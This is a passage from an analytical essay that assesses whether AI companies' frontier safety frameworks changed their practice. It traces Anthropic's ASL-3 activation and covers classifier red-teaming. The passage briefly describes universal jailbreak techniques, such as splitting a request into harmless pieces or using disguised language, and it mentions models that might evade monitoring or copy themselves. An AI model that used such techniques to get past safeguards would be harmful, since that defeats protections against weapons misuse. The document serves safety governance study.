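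That post did go beyond what most companies were willing to write down, even later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic was the only one of twelve developers that documented a comparable position in detail, and the median score for having such a position was zero. This comparison shows that the post was not standard in the industry, but it can't show what Anthropic would have done without a policy.

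### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) separates old safeguards from new procedures even more clearly. OpenAI wrote that it "already has extensive safety processes in place", such as system cards, red teaming, refusals and monitoring for jailbreaks. It added three "safety baselines": tighter security, limits on which models it could release, and limits on which it could develop further. All three affected only models that scored high or critical in some category of risk, and OpenAI had published no scores.

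Eleven duties applied at once. Six look new:

- to test models during training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled;
- to keep a scorecard of each model's risk, before and after safeguards;
- to send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board;
- to set up a Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence;
- to let independent parties audit the test results;
- to hold safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year.

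OpenAI was already doing two others, monitoring for misuse and giving outside researchers access to its models, which it promised to "continue". In October it had announced the Preparedness team, which was to do most of the work, so the team counts as planned. The record does not show what OpenAI did before on the last two, forecasting risks and searching for kinds of risk nobody had listed.

The testing duty is the clause most likely to go beyond earlier practice. OpenAI promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, without safeguards. ARC Evals had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged at the time. The framework addressed this limitation nine months later, although OpenAI may have run such tests privately in the meantime.

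Several of the other duties were so loose that they would be hard to break. Leadership, the board or the advisory group's chair could change how often the monthly reports appeared. The group would decide how often to hold audits. Leadership appointed the group's members and could make decisions without it. The board could reverse leadership's decisions, but OpenAI described the board as its "ultimate governing body", so this probably put into writing a power the board already had. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, described the result as a mix of rearranged existing teams and new ones.

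A framework can create duties that the developer has not yet begun to carry out. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an analyst of AI companies' safety policies, complained that it was "not clear what OpenAI is doing right now". OpenAI was adopting the framework that day, but it had not launched the scorecard, and its sample evaluations had entries such as "X% vs Y%" in place of results. Fourteen months later, in an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that it had carried out one of the duties by establishing the Safety Advisory Group.

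### Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024

On a strict reading, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gave the company no duties that it could have breached on 17 May 2024. The company wrote only that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It also aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks appeared.

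If an assessor counts aims as duties, the testing schedule is the part of the frameworks most likely to be new. Assuming the companies measure effective compute in the same way, a hundredfold increase in a model's effective compute would lead to six further tests under OpenAI's framework, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

The tests already existed. Google DeepMind noted in the framework that it was running evaluations for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and in its announcement it presented the framework as building on its own research (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the company had been working on "early warning" systems for more than a year, and the framework turned that work into a set of protocols.

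The safeguards come closest to openly codifying existing practice. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, and labelled the lowest level of each "Status quo". For security this meant measures such as multi-factor authentication and basic access controls, and for released models it meant safety training and filters against general misuse. The higher levels went well beyond that, up to hardware on which staff could not reach the weights. But in May 2024 these levels were only options, because Google DeepMind had left it to a later version to decide which level would go with which dangerous ability.

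IBM went further in the same direction. Its document summarises existing governance practices, so everything in it belongs under "practised". METR did not count the document as a framework.

### The charge that frameworks only write down the status quo

The counts make it possible to state the codification charge precisely. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. On the day of adoption, the duties that applied to existing models required nothing the company was not already doing or planning.
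2. All the other duties concerned models more dangerous than any it had, and the company could rewrite those duties before such a model arrived.
3. A framework goes beyond existing practice only if it obliges the company to do something it would not otherwise have done.
4. So, on the day of adoption, the framework did not go beyond existing practice.

Few critics have made exactly this argument. Stein-Perlman came nearest, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. He pointed out that the framework often uses the word "aim" and never "commit", and concluded that it mostly explained a little about Google DeepMind's plans for testing. He thought those plans were reasonable but was not surprised by them, because the company had published a good paper on such tests two months before.

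Campos made a similar point about frameworks in general, writing that they allow "weak commitments within a large framework that could in theory be strong" and that companies should rename them "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He added that nobody had offered evidence that a framework of this kind had ever improved substantially within a few years. That matters for premise 2, because Anthropic had left ASL-4 blank and promised to fill it in later.

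However, Campos mostly made a different criticism, that the frameworks are inadequate. He compared them with ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, and objected that companies had not put numbers on the risks they would accept or searched systematically for risks they had missed. Collman, Rogero and Brewer similarly objected that none of the five frameworks they reviewed stated how much risk would remain after safeguards or how likely the tests were to miss a dangerous ability. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster unless developers stop, though they wrote only for themselves. They mentioned in passing that Anthropic already applied ASL-2, but did not criticize the policy for this.

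The inadequacy charge is that a framework falls short of what safety would require, and the codification charge is that it only writes down what the company already does. A framework can be open to one charge and not the other. OpenAI's promise to test after every doubling of effective compute went beyond its earlier practice, as far as anyone can tell. Collman and colleagues still thought it inadequate, because a model might gain a dangerous ability after growing by half, before the next test was due. Conversely, if a company's precautions were already excellent and its framework simply recorded them, the codification charge would be correct but would give little reason for concern.

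Collman and colleagues also described OpenAI's framework as "more of a ceiling", meaning that it shows the most caution the public can expect. This raises a worry about compliance, because the company's practice may fall short of the text. It is also evidence against codification, since a company that merely codifies its practice already does what the text says, although people sometimes quote remarks like this as evidence for codification.

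Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, sorted the published criticism of frameworks into complaints that they are too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify from outside. These complaints are about adequacy, and each could be true even of a framework that greatly changed its company's practice. Vagueness, though, also makes it harder to tell whether a framework only codifies existing practice. SaferAI found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to major decisions such as pausing development. Almost any conduct satisfies a duty worded that way, so nobody can show that it requires more than the company was already doing. SaferAI also warned that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, which is one reason ten of Anthropic's 24 duties were classed as "impossible to tell".

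Premise 1 fails for Anthropic and OpenAI as stated, because five of Anthropic's duties and six of OpenAI's look new. It is much more plausible if limited to safeguards, because outsiders can't identify any new protective measure for existing models in either company's framework. For Google DeepMind, even the original premise is close to true. The charge is therefore partly right, and how much that matters depends on how much one values procedures. Quarterly reports and scheduled tests don't stop anyone from stealing model weights, but without the tests a company may not find out that it needs better protection.

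Even where premise 1 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A rule that only matches existing practice when it is adopted can still prevent the company from cutting back that practice later, as the rule on staff testing did at the invented developer Corvid. The argument needs the stronger premise that the company would have *kept* to its existing practice without the rule, which a comparison of texts can't show. Because written rules can prevent later cuts, some people value codification for its own sake, especially now that some laws can hold companies to what they have written.

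### The reply that the conditions were the point

Supporters of frameworks can comfortably accept most of premise 1. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* defines a responsible scaling policy as a statement of how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until the protections improve. On this definition, a framework is supposed to begin with existing practice. If the current safeguards are good enough for the current models, a rule for those models should look like a description of what the company already does, and the substance of the framework is in the conditions on going further.

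Anthropic said that the commitments in its policy mainly concerned "future more powerful versions of Claude", and that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to matter within a year or two. Counting the duties in force on the first day leaves out these later constraints and shows only what changed in September 2023, when the policy was not designed to change much.

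Paul Christiano, who developed the idea at ARC Evals, described how a requirement of this kind could affect a company before it applies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he argued that Anthropic's policy reduced risk by creating urgency around protective measures and by making a pause more likely if those measures were not ready in time. A company that has publicly tied its next model to a level of security has a reason to start working on that security now. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked at MIRI, argued that people calling for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, while good frameworks offered a concrete one.

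Neither of them was a neutral observer, since Christiano had advised on frameworks and promoted them, and Hubinger worked for the company whose policy was under discussion. Christiano also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Still, the reply exposes a weakness in premise 2, which assumes that a duty can have no influence before it applies. But the reply holds only if the conditions are clear enough for someone to notice when a model meets them, and if the company can't easily rewrite them first.

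Anthropic wrote in the policy that it was already preparing the ASL-3 measures and had started on the security work. Supporters could take this as an early sign of the policy's influence, through the urgency that Christiano described. It may equally mean that Anthropic had decided to improve its security before it wrote the policy, in which case even some of the requirements for future models described work it already planned.

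## Judging requirements that apply only to more capable future models

Most of the case for frameworks concerns requirements that no model had triggered when the companies wrote them. Anthropic told the British government in October 2023 that its promise to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework also focused on safeguards for models more capable than any it had.

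According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), rules of this kind should suit both people who fear AI and people who think it is too early to worry. Development stops only if tests find dangerous abilities, and it resumes once protections improve.

A requirement that covers only more capable future models doesn't apply to anything when a company adopts it, so it has to be compared with the company's planned practice, not its current practice. In the notation used for treaties, *b* becomes the protection the company would have reached without a framework by the time a dangerous model existed, perhaps years later. By then the company may have more money, a larger security team and new legal duties.

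The requirement may also never apply, either because no model reaches the threshold or because the company deletes the rule first. A rough way to allow for this is

expected depth = *p* × *s* × (*r* − *b*)

where *p* is the chance that a model reaches the threshold and the company recognises it, and *s* is the chance that the rule still stands when that happens. Suppose a rule demands ten more weeks of testing than the company would otherwise do. If *p* is 80 percent and *s* is 50 percent, the expected depth is four weeks. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, and the formula leaves out any work the company does early because it sees the requirement coming. But it does show why a severe rule can be worth less than a mild one that is sure to apply.

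Three tests help to fill in the terms.

1. *Is the safeguard specified closely enough to fail?* If no outcome would count as a breach, *r* has no definite value.
2. *Would commercial need, protection against theft or the law have produced it anyway?* Each of these raises *b*.
3. *What lets the developer out?* Exceptions, discretion and the power to amend the text all lower *s*.

### The original ASL-3 standard

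Anthropic (2023) classified a model as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. A model also qualified if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

Only the second condition had a numerical threshold. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each about two to eight hours' work for a human expert. In one, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 a try, and it met the condition if it passed at least half the tasks. Anyone with the results could check whether a model had met this condition, but the misuse condition depended on judgement, and Anthropic conceded that people still disagreed about which threats mattered.

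The table applies the first two tests to the main ASL-3 safeguards. The answers in the last column are estimates, because Anthropic's plans at the time were private.

| ASL-3 safeguard | Could Anthropic fail it? | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Make theft of model weights unlikely for hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, and expensive for states | Hard to show unless a theft occurs | Partly, since the weights are valuable property |
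| Restrict knowledge of training methods to staff who need it | Yes | Probably, to protect trade secrets |
| Release the model only if world-class experts, after dozens of hours on each topic, fail to get seriously dangerous help from it | Yes | Probably not |
| Scan use for attempts at catastrophic misuse and keep records for at least 30 days | Yes | Scanning probably, record-keeping less clearly |
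| Log and monitor the company's own use of the model | Yes | Unclear |
| Fix dangerous flaws promptly, for example within half the time a catastrophe would take | Hardly, since nobody knows that time | Partly, to protect its reputation |
| Tell other developers about incidents and red-teaming results | Hardly, given exceptions for law and security | Partly, given its White House pledge to share information |
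| Define ASL-4 and its tests before training an ASL-3 model | Yes | No, since ASL-4 exists only in the policy |

The rule on expert testing is the best candidate for a deep requirement. Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts before it had a policy, but it had not published what it would do if they found something dangerous. Under ASL-3, a bad result would stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Customers had no reason to ask for that, and the companies' White House pledge committed them to testing but not to acting on the results. The requirement is weaker because Anthropic would choose the experts and decide whether the help they got from the model was dangerous enough to block its release.

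Security is harder to judge, because any company would try to stop rivals and criminals from stealing its main product. Anthropic may have gone further than commercial interest required by promising some protection against states and by promising to have the measures in place *before* training an ASL-3 model. The commercial reason for security would be strongest after training, once the weights were worth stealing. Anthropic expected the security and testing rules to take "substantial effort, investment, and planning", but this is evidence of depth only if it would not have made the same effort for other reasons.

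As for ways out, Anthropic's board could amend the standard, and Anthropic could loosen it in an emergency after consulting governments.

### ASL-4 before anyone had defined it

ASL-4 fails the first test because Anthropic had not yet defined its requirements in 2023. The company guessed that the standard might include security stronger than that of the best-protected technology companies, evidence that the model would not undermine its own safeguards, and outside audits. It warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version.

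If a model came close to the next level, which was still undefined, Anthropic promised not to resume training until it had defined that level and put the matching security in place. Taken literally, this made the unwritten standard stricter than any of the written ones.

Anthropic would be writing the ASL-4 standard when it already knew which safeguards it could afford and how far along they were. It could set the requirement at the level it was going to reach anyway, and the standard would then not require anything extra. An assessor can check for early work on the safeguards. Anthropic thought in 2023 that ASL-4 security would probably need several years of advance planning, so if it wrote the standard shortly before the deadline without that planning, the standard would probably be close to what it already had.

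### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI set different requirements for High capability in each area. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then apply strong security controls, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. Before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. For AI self-improvement, the only requirement is security controls.

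According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revision set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In practice, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a risk has been sufficiently minimized. OpenAI gave examples of safeguards, such as resistance to jailbreaks, but said they were not a definitive checklist. Releasing a model with High capability and no safeguards would clearly breach the rule, but if OpenAI chose weak safeguards, a breach would be very hard to prove.

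Stronger filters were a natural next step for OpenAI even without the framework, because it had already trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and was monitoring for misuse. The law explains the safeguards less well, at least on OpenAI's account, because OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework included internal practices that went beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could still have planned those practices for commercial reasons. The safeguards for internal use are harder to explain commercially, because customers never see them and they can slow OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI also had a selfish motive for these, since a model able to defeat its monitoring would threaten its control over everything else.

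At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This looks like a deep requirement, because staff would know whether work had stopped and a company has little commercial reason to stop it. But OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. If it specified the safeguards and controls by then, it would never have to halt, and the depth of the requirement would depend on what it had specified.

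One of the triggers may also come late. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, for several months. After three months at that pace, it would already have built about three generations. OpenAI also gave an earlier warning sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human, but set no figure for it.

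### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In May 2024 it had not yet decided which safeguards would go with which level. By the third version of its framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers, it had matched its thresholds to security levels from a RAND scale and given reasons for each match. One reason is that a thief who stole a model at one of these levels might use it to build more powerful models.

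Google DeepMind's framework is more specific than OpenAI's security standard, but it only recommended stronger security for more capable models, and it said only that release safeguards "may include" certain measures. It described its levels for models that might work against their developers as exploratory. A company can ignore a recommendation without breaching anything, so the framework specifies the security precisely but doesn't clearly commit the company to providing it. Google also has plenty of other reasons to defend its systems against well-funded attackers, so it might strengthen security even without the framework. The recommended security levels are useful mainly because anyone who learns what security a later model had can compare it with them.

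### What two studies of the wording can show

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how strongly the framework directs the people who have to apply it. They used a method from the study of affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for its users. They classified each passage by whether it *allows*, *encourages*, *requests* or *demands* an action by OpenAI's chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

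Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework contains requests but no demands. OpenAI tracks three areas of risk, which leaves 21 of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature, without priority for testing. As in the 2023 version, the company's leadership can act without the advisory group and the board can reverse leadership's decisions, but Coggins and colleagues rated the board's role as a request too. They concluded that the framework guarantees no safeguards or tests.

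Coggins and colleagues reach part of that conclusion by arguing that the framework cannot require anything because it is materially just a PDF file. The same is true of any company policy, so this isn't evidence about OpenAI in particular. A much better reason is that OpenAI chose to give the chief executive the power to go ahead without the advisory group. Coggins and colleagues also wrote that the chief executive co-led the board committee that oversees him, but they relied on OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which doesn't establish who led it when they wrote.

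For an assessor, the study is mostly useful for the third test. It shows that OpenAI can easily escape its requirements, which lowers *s*. The researchers did not compare the requirements with OpenAI's existing practice, so the study doesn't show that the two match. They did notice that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for problems the framework does not prioritise, such as bias and hallucination, so in those areas its practice went further than the framework.

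One passage that Coggins and colleagues quote is better evidence of codification. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. The labels had made no difference to what OpenAI did, so dropping them brought the text into line with its practice. Coggins and colleagues interpret the change as encouraging OpenAI to release medium-risk models, which seems to read too much into it.

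In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and marked down phrases like "we may consider". The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical target for its release safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest for promising to halt development when safeguards fall short, with 50 percent each.

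These scores are a good guide to the first test and a partial guide to the third, but they can't be used for the second. The researchers compared each framework with an ideal and deliberately ignored system cards and research papers, where most evidence of actual practice is. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers did not credit it for searching for unknown risks because its framework did not mention the practice.

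So a low total doesn't prove that a framework only codifies existing practice. xAI scored only 16 percent, yet it had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. On that point, its weak framework required more than the company was doing. A high score doesn't prove depth either. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent for stating how secure its models must be, the best result of the twelve. The researchers suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. In the formula above, *r* is high but *p* is low. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

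The researchers list other limits. They scored whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well even if its threshold was too high to catch anything. Scoring also involved judgement, despite detailed checklists.

### When a rival goes ahead

Several frameworks contain an exception that applies when competitors are less careful. The idea goes back to METR, which worried in 2023 that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones kept scaling quickly, leaving the world no safer. METR suggested that a developer might continue scaling if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and had tried every other way to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

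In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. If OpenAI does adjust them, the framework requires it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

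Under METR's version, the company has to concede that its work has become dangerous, which is embarrassing enough to discourage casual use. Under OpenAI's, it has to claim nearly the opposite, that lowering its safeguards adds little danger. That claim becomes easier to make as the rival's conduct gets worse, because once one dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second adds less risk.

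An exception like OpenAI's makes the requirement depend on what other developers do. Let *m* be the protection applied by the rival, which may have no framework of its own. OpenAI must reach *r* until the exception applies, after which it need only exceed *m*. If OpenAI would have stayed slightly ahead of that rival without any framework, then *b* is also slightly above *m*, and the depth of the requirement falls to almost zero.

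Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Its first policy, in 2023, was stricter on a related point. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring danger, explicitly to avoid a "race to the bottom". Meta built a comparison with rivals into its threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta's model would therefore not cross the threshold if a rival's could do the same thing.

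The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. This concern is fair, since a framework that drove its own developer out of the market would protect nobody. But flexibility weakens the requirement when a company is most tempted to cut its safeguards, which is also when a fixed rule would require the most change from what the company would otherwise do.

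OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders something to check. But its Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals' models and safeguards in its ordinary judgement of whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. If the group accepted weaker protection because of rivals' models or safeguards, OpenAI would not have to call it an adjustment, and outsiders might not find out.

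## Tracing which safeguards were added when thresholds were reached

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards it had first described in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported models at or near their own thresholds later in 2025. Assessors could then examine what companies did when a conditional requirement took effect, as well as what they had promised.

A company that publishes a framework and later adds a filter may have added it because a large customer asked for one, so the order of events alone is weak evidence that the framework caused the change. Social scientists explain single cases like this with *process tracing*. They work out which intermediate steps should have occurred if each explanation were true, then look for those steps in the record.

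If a framework caused a safeguard, work on it should have started because a model was nearing a threshold, or because staff expected one to. The safeguard should have had drawbacks the company would otherwise have avoided, such as using more computing power or annoying customers. Documents from the time should cite the framework as the reason for adding it.

If a developer would have added a safeguard even without its framework, work on the safeguard may have begun before the framework existed or followed some other event, such as an attempted theft. We would also expect the safeguard to roughly pay for itself, staff to mention the framework late and mainly in public statements, and competitors with no such rule to add the same safeguard at about the same time.

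A piece of evidence counts only as far as one explanation predicts it better than the other does. In symbols, with *E* for the evidence,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(*E* if the framework was the cause) / P(*E* if it was not)

A demanding or selective action is stronger evidence that a framework led to a safeguard than an acknowledgement in a paper. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose staff would credit the framework nine times out of ten when it was the real reason for a safeguard, and six times out of ten when it wasn't, because companies like to cite their policies. Finding such a credit multiplies the odds that the framework was the reason by 1.5, so an assessor who thought the chance was 50 percent should raise it to 60 percent. Now suppose a company releases two models together and adds safeguards only to the one near the threshold. If that is four times as likely when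 the framework is the cause, the assessor should move from 50 to 80 percent.

### How Anthropic came to activate ASL-3

By 2025 Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to cover any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it explained that they applied both to models that had reached the threshold and to models the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

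According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most capable model, whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready in advance and expected to have to debug them.

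Tests did not settle whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. That was about 2.5 times as much, below the 2.8 times Anthropic had set as its level of concern, and every plan still contained critical errors. But some outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still expressed high uncertainty about whether its best models met the threshold.

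Anthropic called the activation precautionary, which slightly understates the part its policy played. Because the rule put the burden of proof on the company, an ambiguous result led to stronger safeguards. A company without such a rule could have noted that the same result fell below its level of concern and released the model with its existing filters.

Anthropic applied the new safeguards to some models and not others, and the division followed the tests that its policy required. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which had raised scores by a factor of 1.7 in the same trial, alongside Opus 4 but kept it at ASL-2. Later the company applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but not to the smaller Haiku 4.5. If bad publicity or customer demand had been the main reason for the safeguards, Anthropic would probably have put them on every model it sold.

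The contrast between the most capable model and the cheaper ones shows that the thresholds determined where the safeguards went. It is weaker evidence that there would have been none without a policy, because a sensible company might well have protected its most capable model first anyway and saved money by leaving the cheaper ones without safeguards.

### The classifiers and what they cost

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that check users' messages and Claude's responses, and block the exchange if either concerns the forbidden part of weapons work. To train them, the developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics and have a language model generate many examples of each. The classifier for Claude's responses scores the text as it is written, so it can stop an answer partway through.

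The safeguards are aimed at universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past them on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic reasons that a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with a long series of steps over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025, four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. They state in a footnote on the first page that they did the work as part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments, so staff had named the framework as their reason before any model needed the safeguard. The footnote is weaker evidence because it is a single line and companies have an interest in making such statements, but its date makes it more useful than an explanation written afterwards.

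The researchers first built a prototype and invited 405 people to make it answer ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The team then trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it.

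| Version | How well it resisted attack | Extra computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Not published | Much higher than in later versions |
| Practical version, January 2025 | Refused over 95% of automated attacks, against 14% without classifiers | 23.7% | Up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Second generation, January 2026 | No jailbreak answered all eight target questions in full detail, in over 1,700 hours of human attacks | Under a fortieth of an intermediate design | 0.05% of real traffic flagged |

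The strongest human test and the costs published in early 2025 were for different versions of the safeguard. The one Anthropic used on Opus 4 was not exactly the same as either version, and at first it covered only biological weapons. Anthropic described its computing cost only as "moderate", so the amount spent in May 2025 is uncertain. The published figure for the practical version, about $24 added to every $100 spent on running the model, gives a sense of scale.

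There is little apparent commercial reason to spend that much. Few customers choose a chatbot for how well it resists misuse by bioterrorists, and filters wrongly block some paying biologists and chemists. In the 2023 record, Anthropic already claimed to use classifier-based filters, so some filtering would have continued without the policy. The new spending went toward making the filters hard to defeat.

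The safeguards could be defeated. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 serious weaknesses from 695,000 attempts against the older design. Four of those jailbreaks got answers to all the target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and by the attackers' own estimates each took an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers hid requests in harmless-looking pieces or made the model answer in disguised language. These tricks also made the model less competent. Two of them cut its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

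Cunningham and colleagues responded by having one classifier read each answer together with the question that prompted it. Attackers found only two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, but this intermediate design used about 50 percent more compute than the old one. To reduce this, the researchers screened all traffic with a check that needs very little compute because it reuses the model's internal calculations, and passed only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifiers. The finished system used less than a fortieth of the intermediate design's compute. If the old design added the 23.7 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the finished system adds a little under 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40). This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

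Sharma and colleagues presented the first system's drawbacks as compatible with practical use. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that its computing demands and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They were introducing a successor, so they had a reason to emphasize the first system's faults. Even so, Anthropic appears to have first run a safeguard that used a lot of computing power and then worked to reduce that use, as one would expect if a rule required the safeguard before it was convenient.

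Anthropic's choice to use classifiers in May 2025 is better evidence of the policy's influence than its continued use of them in 2026, because their overhead had fallen from 24 percent to 1 percent. A company with no framework might well run a filter with 1 percent overhead, but far fewer companies would run one with 24 percent.

Anthropic made less progress on some other protections against misuse. In May 2025 it had promised more powerful "offline" classifiers, which search past conversations for jailbreaks and so do not have to keep up with a live exchange. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. It had also taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks that it learned of privately. It knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch. It was still paying up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100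 people a month were trying to find one.

### Limits on outgoing data and other security work

For the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic published a list of measures to stop outsiders from copying its model weights. The most unusual was a limit on how much data can leave the computers where the weights are stored. Weights take up several terabytes, so the limit slows a thief who has already broken in. For illustration, copying a two-terabyte file at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which leaves time for someone to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

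Anthropic wrote that many of its other controls followed the practice of security-conscious organisations elsewhere, and that only the limits on outgoing data were more experimental. Building those limits had forced staff to work out how data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect intrusions. Ordinary commercial security needs would probably have led Anthropic to map those flows eventually, but are less likely to have led it to design a control around the size of model weights.

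The other headline measures are harder to credit to the policy:

- Any employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic had discussed this control in a post of July 2023, two months before it published its policy.
- Company laptops run only approved software, a familiar defence against malware.
- Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature from the author.

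The July 2023 post is evidence against the framework's influence, because it shows that Anthropic planned this control before the company published its first policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Anthropic was drafting that policy by then. But other careful organisations already use the control, and it protects a company's most valuable property, so a framework isn't needed to explain its use.

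Even the size of the change is unclear. Anthropic's longer report on the activation mentions more than 100 *new* controls, while its shorter announcement mentions more than 100 controls without calling them new. An assessor comparing practice before and after needs to know whether all of them were new. In the policy, Anthropic had also expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" roles. The published figure could reflect hiring to reach that range or a generous count.

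ASL-3 security was also meant to stop only some attackers, namely criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. It did not cover states that single Anthropic out, or staff who have, or can request, access to systems that handle the weights, an exclusion that Anthropic had made more precise that same month. Covering fewer kinds of attackers makes it more likely that ordinary good security would have been enough.

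### Karnofsky's account from inside the company

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest testimony about what Anthropic's responsible scaling policy caused. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and began advising Anthropic heavily on its own about a year after the company adopted it. He joined the staff full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite published in February 2026. That day, he also gave a long personal account of what the old policy had and had not achieved.

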